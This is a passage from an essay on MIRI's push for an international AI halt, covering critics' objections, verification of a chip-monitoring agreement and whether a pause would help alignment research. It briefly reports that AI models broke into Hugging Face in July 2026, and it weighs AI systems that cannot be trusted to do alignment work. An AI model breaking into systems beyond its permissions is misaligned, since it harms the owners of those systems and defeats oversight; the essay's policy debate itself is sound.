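Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, whom Bourgon thanked for help with the update, dissented from it in a footnote. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to policy in the short term but thought its real advantage lay in research. She wanted MIRI to do more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards based on sound measurements. She would have aimed this work at government science advisers and decision makers in the AI companies, and she expected persuading them to achieve more than hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

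MIRI partly followed this advice. It built a technical governance team, and the draft agreement cites work on verification that Thiergart wrote with Aaron Scher. But the team's work supports a halt, while Thiergart had wanted more attention to standards for AI that companies were still building.

A commenter on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* thought researchers might solve alignment, or at least understand it far better, within ten years. By the commenter's count, only ten to twenty people had tried an original approach, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they were sure that absolute rest existed. Progress seemed impossible until Einstein dropped that assumption, and then it came quickly. The commenter wanted more people with unusual ideas to work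 on alignment, and worried that MIRI's pessimism would put them off.

This is a good objection to judging the whole subject by MIRI's failure. It is a weaker reason to expect success, because the examples come from scientists whose ideas worked, and none of them had to finish before someone else built something lethal. MIRI staff's median estimate at the time was nine years until AGI. A breakthrough in year ten might come too late, but a halt would give the same researchers more time.

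Someone who is evidently Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, worried that MIRI would stake everything on alignment being difficult. If alignment then seemed to most people to be going well, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI and its allies could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other warnings. Dai also thought MIRI was overconfident, as he believed it had been years earlier about how quickly it could solve alignment itself. He put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, which he considered more than enough to justify something like a pause.

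MIRI's defenders replied that it should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. The staff member also said that MIRI could make its case to policymakers without convincing them that alignment was generations away. It was easier to show them that nobody had solved the problem, that experts disagreed about how to solve it, and that many leaders in the field thought they might fail.

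Dai's worry has since become more pressing. OpenAI can point to large improvements in how well GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits, and a policymaker may not see why MIRI regards them as weak evidence about a far more capable system. MIRI's modest argument, that the problem is unsolved, is much less vulnerable to such results than a claim that extinction is nearly certain.

### Could a halt work?

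Many objections to a halt assume that one country would have to stop while its rivals continued. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined supporter of a pause complains of never getting past this point to the real difficulties, such as China signing an agreement and then secretly breaking it. The essay quotes the passage of Yudkowsky's book that rejects a unilateral halt and asks for enough major powers to say they are willing to halt together. MIRI has also collected statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures to show that China is willing to discuss AI governance, which is a much smaller commitment than admitting inspectors to data centers.

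Scher and colleagues admit that cheating remains a risk, and that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a covert project reach superintelligence first and abandoning the agreement to build it themselves. They also accept that someone could use the agreement's monitoring of chips and researchers for authoritarian ends. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company did build an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it.

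MIRI thought in 2025 that the proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that progress in AI could weaken it. Once somebody has trained a dangerous AI, governments must control the use of chips as well as training, which requires far more intrusive inspection. A limit on new training wouldn't remove the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

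### Would it help if it did?

Some critics think a halt would also slow alignment research. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* treats the years before GPT-3 as a natural experiment. Researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory and small experiments, and MIRI, which was at the forefront, failed. The paper argues that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, and that researchers who can't build stronger models will run out of useful things to study.

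During a halt, researchers could go on studying existing models, which nobody has come close to understanding, and the technical body could authorize specialized training for safety, so the field wouldn't return to where it was in 2019. But the objection has some force against a halt of several decades, because if the hardest problems appear only in more capable systems, researchers would have to solve them without seeing them. MIRI thinks such problems are too dangerous to study by trial and error, which helps explain why Soares wants smarter researchers.

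Scher and colleagues also considered a short pause in which AIs would do the alignment research. They thought this might work if the companies had a detailed plan and were far more cautious than they are now, but called it an irresponsible gamble because early AGIs might not be able to solve the problem and people might not be able to trust their work. They thought a five-year pause could still reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough.

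In a discussion of *New report*, the LessWrong post about the draft agreement, one participant answered critics who say the draft has no exit plan. The participant said the agreement would set up an international body able to change the rules, and didn't think the main rival proposal had a better way out. The body could lift the restrictions, but it would still have to decide when to do so, and its two founding members would each have a veto.

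The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander therefore thinks much of humanity's chance of survival depends on companies that take alignment seriously. He worries that campaigners could spoil that chance by urging those companies to stop alone and their safety researchers to quit. Mowshowitz disagrees and thinks that people who leave a major company while raising the alarm clearly do some good.

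MIRI asks for a joint halt, so Alexander's criticism doesn't directly address its proposal. But MIRI itself called success through policy very unlikely, and it has no comparable plan for a world in which the companies keep going. How much that matters depends on how likely those companies are to align a superintelligence without a halt. Someone who puts the chance at 40% would see a great loss if the companies' best safety researchers left, while someone who puts it at 1%, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view, would see very little.
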